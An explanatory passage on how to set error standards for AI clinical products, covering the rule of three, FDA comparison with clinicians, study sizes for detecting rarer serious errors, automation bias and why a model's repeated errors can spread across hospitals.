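No finite test can prove that a system never fails, since the rule of three always gives an upper bound on the failure rate above zero. A zero-error standard would also exclude products that make fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work. Granstedt and colleagues argue that AI devices don't need to be perfect to be useful, especially if they improve on existing care. For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice".

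Comparing an AI product with people takes a large study when errors are rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 notes written with the product and 2,300 written without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it had halved the rate of serious errors from 2% to 1%. Because of automation bias, they should also compare clinicians who use the product with clinicians who don't.

A model and a doctor with equal error rates may not cause equal harm, because plausible errors are harder to catch. A model that gets a drug interaction wrong could also repeat the error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's error affects that doctor's patients. A sensible standard would require a product to do at least as well as current practice overall, with a stricter limit on severe errors that it makes consistently.
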